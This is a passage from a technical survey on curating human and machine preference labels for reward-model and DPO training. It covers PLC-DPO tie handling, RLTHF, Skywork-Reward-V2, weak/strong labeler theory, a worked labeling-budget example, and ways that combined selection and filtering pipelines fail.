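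The likely reason is how PLC-DPO centers the margins. Suppose the margins have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, both temperatures are 1, and the starting weights are 0.6 for clean, 0.2 for flipped and 0.2 for tie.

| Implicit margin | z | Clean | Flipped | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.09 |

The tie weight is highest for the pair with an average margin, where the policy already favors the response that the label prefers. The pair with a margin of zero looks mostly flipped because its margin is well below average. The tie weight at z = 0 also equals its starting value, which the developer chooses, so the low averages on MultiPref partly reflect that choice.

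PLC-DPO can still reduce the harm from ties without identifying them as ties. At a margin of 0.5, plain DPO would give every pair a pull of 0.38 towards its label. PLC-DPO's average weights give a pull of 0.09 for added ties and 0.17 for other pairs. Less than a tenth of that difference comes from the change in the tie weight, and the rest comes from the clean and flipped weights. This fits the training results, in which PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points as the share of added ties rose from zero to 30%.

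The margin was better at finding reversed labels. When Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, the flipped weight separated the reversed labels from the rest with an AUROC of 0.73. A reversed label on a clear pair contradicts what the policy has learned from many similar pairs, so its margin tends to be strongly negative. Ties have no distinctive margin, because clear pairs that the policy has not yet learned also have margins near zero, and Chen and colleagues found large margins on some ties.

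Better centering might improve the tie weight, but it could not distinguish ties from clear pairs that the policy has not learned yet. A policy's margin is reasonable evidence for weakening or reversing a contradicted label, but to decide which pairs should get a tie loss, a developer needs evidence from outside the policy, such as several votes on the same pair or annotators who can mark a tie.

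## Combining selection and filtering in one pipeline, and testing it

Two recent systems seek some uncertain pairs and discard others. Both start with cheap labels, mostly from language models, and use human labels to check or guide them. Because the cheap labels come first, a developer can look for contradicted ones before paying for human labels.

### Asking people where the machine label looks wrong

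*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) first uses GPT-4o to label every pair. It then trains a reward model on those labels and ranks the pairs by score gap, which is positive when the reward model agrees with GPT-4o.

| Score gap | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Clearly positive | Train on the machine label |
| In between | Leave many of these pairs out of the next round of training |
| Negative | Ask a person, starting with the most negative |
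| Beyond a negative cutoff | Reverse the label without asking anyone |

The boundaries are the points where the ranked curve bends sharply. Xu and colleagues expect machine labels in the middle to be right only slightly more than half the time, and they consider human labeling there inefficient. People therefore mostly see high-loss pairs, not near-ties. The next reward model trains on each human label four times, because the machine labels would otherwise outweigh the human ones. Pairs are discarded only temporarily, since the final reward model labels the whole data set.

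On Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, human labels for 6% of the pairs (about 9,700) raised label accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs (about 6,500) raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. At $1 per label, the helpful-harmless labels would cost about $9,700, compared with $161,000 for labeling every pair. Policies trained by DPO on the resulting labels beat the starting model in 58.1% of comparisons on the helpful-harmless data and 62.3% on the Reddit summaries. When the same number of human labels went to random pairs instead, the win rates were 52.5% and 59.8%.

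Neither human labels nor filtering was enough on its own. The next table shows accuracy after five rounds starting from the weaker GPT-4o mini.

| Version | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Filtering, no human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, no filtering or repetition | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

However, Xu and colleagues altered the human labels in this experiment. They trained a reward model on the original labels, reversed those it contradicted (25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels), and treated the result as the truth. Reversing these labels improved the policies trained on them, so many of the originals were probably wrong. But it also made the simulated annotator's answers unusually easy for a reward model to predict. With real annotators, some of the contradicted pairs would be near-ties,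 and paying for labels on them would correct fewer errors.

In *Preference VLM* (2025), a method for robot training, a vision-language model labels most pairs, and people label the uncertain ones, where neither that model nor the reward model is reliable. People therefore label pairs closer to the middle of the ranking, which *RLTHF* mostly avoids.

### Curating 40 million existing pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used 40 million already labeled public preference pairs. Over 99% of the pairs contained text written by language models.

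Human annotators gave priority to pairs that a language model had classed as objective and uncontroversial, which is the reverse of uncertainty sampling. They discarded pairs they could not decide, including some in which the user had asked a vague question and both responses asked for clarification in different words. The system does seek out difficult pairs for its language-model judges. Let p be the probability that the current reward model gives to a human-verified label. If p is at most 0.5, the system retrieves the eight most similar pairs from the unverified pool. Otherwise it retrieves 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.95. The judges label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples.

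After eight rounds of this, reward models filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs. A pair stayed if its original label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs, and with either the best reward model from the earlier rounds or the judges. About 26 million pairs were kept. Liu and colleagues also tried adding the rejected pairs to the training data with their labels reversed.

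On an early version of the data, the average benchmark scores after eight rounds were:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| No curation | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human labels | 74.2 |
| Filtered without human labels, rejected labels reversed | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human labels | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human labels, rejected labels reversed | 83.0 |

Reversing rejected labels helped a lot when the filter had learned from people, but hardly at all otherwise. In a random check of the large-scale filter, people agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, people agreed with only 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the reversed ones, no better than with the stronger model alone.

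The human labels cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. Liu and colleagues report fewer than 500,000 human-verified pairs, but the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week for nine months suggests about 100,000. That many labels would cost $10,000 to $70,000, not counting computing or the unpaid work of the researchers who joined in.

Careful labeling mattered as much as the number of labels. Human curation raised a reward model's score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had written criteria for each pair and could use search engines and language models to help check answers. Liu and colleagues did not compare their retrieval rule with random retrieval under otherwise identical labeling, so the results support the whole pipeline more than the retrieval rule itself.

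### The theory of cheap and expert labelers

*Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) studies a learner that can get labels from a cheap labeler or an expert and is trained to predict the expert's labels. An obvious approach is to train a second model, a difference classifier, to predict where the two labelers disagree, and to use the expert only there.

This can fail no matter how many labels the learner collects. Suppose a language-model judge wrongly prefers the longer response in 20 of every 100 pairs, and the difference classifier catches 15 of them. The other five labels all wrongly favor the longer response, so collecting more of them only strengthens the reward model's bias toward length. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore first cap the rate of disagreements the classifier misses, then minimize the number of questions for the expert.

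Their second idea reduces the number of expert labels needed to train the difference classifier. An active learner requests labels only for items on which its remaining candidate models disagree, so the difference classifier has to be accurate only on those items. If they make up 5% of the pool, training the classifier takes about a twentieth as many expert labels as it would for the whole pool.

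The method saves expert labels if the cheap labeler is often right near the decision boundary. If its errors are concentrated there, later rounds send nearly every question to the expert, and the total number of expert labels is of the same order as without a cheap labeler. This is a concern for preference pairs because, on an exact tie, the expert is equally likely to choose either response and so disagrees with the cheap labeler half the time. A good difference classifier would flag the tie and send it to the expert, even though the expert's answer would be uninformative. A developer needs a separate rule for leaving such pairs out.

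The theory also assumes that at least one available difference classifier misses few disagreements and does not flag too many pairs. The algorithm in *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (2022) does not require an accurate model of the differences. It also handles randomly corrupted labels and does not require the cheap labeler's accuracy in advance.

### Dividing 5,000 labels

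This example, with invented numbers, shows how a developer might combine selection and filtering. The developer has 50,000 unlabeled pairs, a budget of 5,000 human labels and an ensemble of reward models trained on earlier data.

The developer first sets aside 500 random pairs for an audit and buys two labels for each, then sorts the pool by whether the reward models disagree and whether their average prediction is close to 50%.

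| Predictions | Pairs in the pool | Pairs in the audit | First labels to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree, average near 50% | 6,000 | 60 | 2,000 |
| Models disagree, average far from 50% | 4,000 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Models agree on about 50% | 15,000 | 150 | 0 |
| Models agree on a clear winner | 25,000 | 250 | 0 |

The developer uses 1,000 labels for the audit and 3,000 for the selected pairs, which leaves 1,000 for repeats. The developer buys the 3,000 labels in two rounds and retrains the ensemble between them. Xu and colleagues found that several rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2% over a single round, but saw no clear benefit from very small batches. A limit on the number of pairs per topic keeps each round varied.

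The audit tests the decision to buy nothing for the 15,000 pairs in the third row. If the two annotators agree on only about half of the 150 audited pairs, people probably either cannot tell these responses apart or want different things. If they agree on 65%, each picks the more popular response about 77% of the time. In that case, the reward models fail to capture a difference that people can see, and the developer should move some of the budget to these pairs. With 150 pairs, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 50% agreement from 65%.

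Repeats go to surprising labels. Suppose models trained on other pairs contradict 700 of the 3,000 labels. A second annotator confirms 400 of those labels and disagrees with 300, and a third annotator votes on the 300. That uses up the remaining 1,000 labels. What happens next depends on what the developer is training:

| Pairs | Number | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, as predicted | 2,300 | Keep all | Keep the 1,700 that still have a clear winner after retraining |
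| Two matching labels against the prediction | 400 | Keep all | Keep all |
| Votes split two to one | 300 | Keep, with the vote share as the label | Leave out |
| No human label, models agree on a clear winner | 25,000 | Leave out | Add 10,000 with the model's label |

The reward model gets 3,000 pairs, including the close ones. DPO gets 2,100 pairs with human labels and 10,000 with machine labels. The machine-labeled pairs go only to DPO because the reward model already predicts them. The developer should add these pairs to DPO only if people usually agree with the models on the 250 audited pairs in that group. The developer keeps the 600 close pairs and the 300 split ones for a larger policy or a different loss.

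The audited pairs stay out of training entirely. Otherwise, a developer could not use them to check the reward model in later rounds.

### Testing selection and filtering together

To find out whether such a pipeline works, a developer needs four versions of it: random or active selection, each with and without the filter. Comparing the full pipeline with plain random selection is not enough, as these made-up win rates show:

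| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 60% | 63% |
| Active selection | 63% | 62% |

The full pipeline beats plain random selection by 2 points, but filtering random pairs is simpler and works better. The filter raises the win rate by 3 points with random selection and lowers it by 1 point with active selection. The difference between those two effects, −4 points, is the interaction. It is harder to measure than any single version's result because it combines the noise from all four versions. If win rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting this interaction 90% of the time takes about 11 runs per version, or 44 in all.

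All four versions must cost the same, counting the starting labels, the repeats, the labels that the filter throws away and the computing cost of selection. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which studies reward models that score each step of a solution, is a partial example. It compared 256,000 actively selected examples with 256,000 random ones, using the same annotator for both, and found that the selected ones gave better results. This controls for the amount of training data and the source of the labels, but the costs were not equal because the active method had to examine more than a million examples to find the ones it kept.

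The test set should be a random sample of the prompts the model will face, drawn before any selection or filtering, with several human labels per pair. Repeated labels let the developer report results separately for pairs with a clear majority and pairs with split votes. On split pairs, the developer should score a reward model on how closely its predicted probability matches the vote share, not only on whether it picks the majority.

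Comparing two policies takes many more judgments than people tend to expect. Lee gives the approximate number needed for a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level:

n = 2.63 / δ²,

where δ is the distance between the win rate and 50%, leaving out ties. A win rate of 60% takes about 260 judgments, 55% takes 1,050 and 52% takes 6,600. The last figure is larger than the whole training budget in the example. With 500 judgments, a developer can reliably detect only win rates of about 57% or more, and a failure to find a smaller difference does not show that two policies are equally good. Lee also proves that if differences are spread across many kinds of prompt, no way of distributing the judgments does much better than sampling each kind in proportion to its frequency.

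No published study appears to have compared selection alone, filtering alone, both, and neither on human preference pairs at equal cost. *RLTHF* comes close, testing human labels on random pairs, human labels on selected pairs without filtering, and the full method. It doesn't test human labels on random pairs with the same filtering and repetition, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing the right pairs to show people.

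Research on images has come closer. In *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025) alternate between selecting images and filtering their labels. When the filter rejects a label, the method treats that part of the data as still uncovered and picks a similar image as a replacement. They compared the method with random selection and ordinary active selection, usually after filtering all the training sets. At a noise rate of 50%, they also trained on all the labels without filtering. Their method beat the active rule it was built on in most of these tests. But most of the label errors were artificial, and an image usually has one correct label, while a preference pair may not have one.

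### How the combination fails

A filter can delete pairs that a developer has just selected and paid to label. The selected examples in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* had a consistently higher training loss than random ones, so a loss filter would probably reject more of them. Some difference is normal because selected pairs are harder. The filter may be removing useful pairs if it rejects selected pairs much more often than audited ones, such as 45% compared with 15%. To check, a developer can pay new annotators to relabel a sample of the rejected pairs. If they confirm the original labels about as often as they do for pairs the filter kept, the filter is wasting the money spent on the rejected pairs.

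Shafir and colleagues replace rejected images with similar ones, which prevents gaps in the data. Doing the same with near-tied preference pairs could mean repeatedly requesting labels that the filter will reject. They also tested a version that gives less priority to areas around rejected labels, based on the estimated error rate. It did slightly better on a set of images where 40% of the human labels were wrong.

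Active selection can also fill a batch with outliers that the model cannot learn. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active-learning methods on questions about photographs, using five models and four data sets. Overall, the methods did no better than random selection. The cause was a group of questions, 25 to 30% of the pool, on which the models stayed unsure throughout training. Many required reading text in the photograph or knowing facts that it did not show. Others were too vague, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects. The methods selected these outliers first and turned to learnable questions only when few outliers were left.

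BALD and a method that chose varied examples had the same problem, so neither disagreement nor diversity reliably prevents it. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly outliers, active selection became two to three times as efficient as random selection. Removing 25% helped less, and removing 10% helped least. This experiment compares selection methods with and without filtering, but the researchers found the outliers by training on labels for the whole pool, which a developer who is still buying labels does not have.

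The equivalent in preference data might be pairs where one response contains a false citation that the reward model can't check. A developer can recognize this kind of pair when selection keeps choosing it but the reward model's accuracy on new examples stays near 50%. If this continues for two or three rounds, the developer should stop buying labels for those pairs or give the reward model a search tool.

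Filtering the test set like the training set can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose half the test pairs are clear and half are close, and two reward models score as follows:

| | Clear pairs | Close pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 55% | 72.5% |
| Model 2 | 88% | 65% | 76.5% |

Removing the close pairs makes Model 1 look better. A developer can catch this by checking whether scores rise as the test filter gets stricter while results on the random sample do not change.

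When the same model selects pairs, labels them and judges the results, its biases, such as a preference for long answers, are hidden at every step. Xu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge their policies because GPT models had supplied the first labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* separated the roles further, with human labels and two outside reward models as judges. A win rate that rises according to the original judge but not according to people or an unrelated model is a sign of this problem.

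Finally, whole topics or groups of people can disappear from the data, even if each step removes only a few pairs. If a topic makes up 4% of the pool, a selection rule that picks it half as often as other topics reduces its share to 2%, and a filter that then drops half of those pairs leaves about 1%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their labeling rules may miss minority preferences. They also had language models record the topic and level of controversy of the pairs they labeled, which makes such losses easy to count. A developer should compare the share of each topic and controversy level before selection, after selection and after filtering, and do the same for prompt languages and, where annotators consent, the groups they belong to. If a share falls sharply, requiring a minimum number of labels for that topic or group would restore it.
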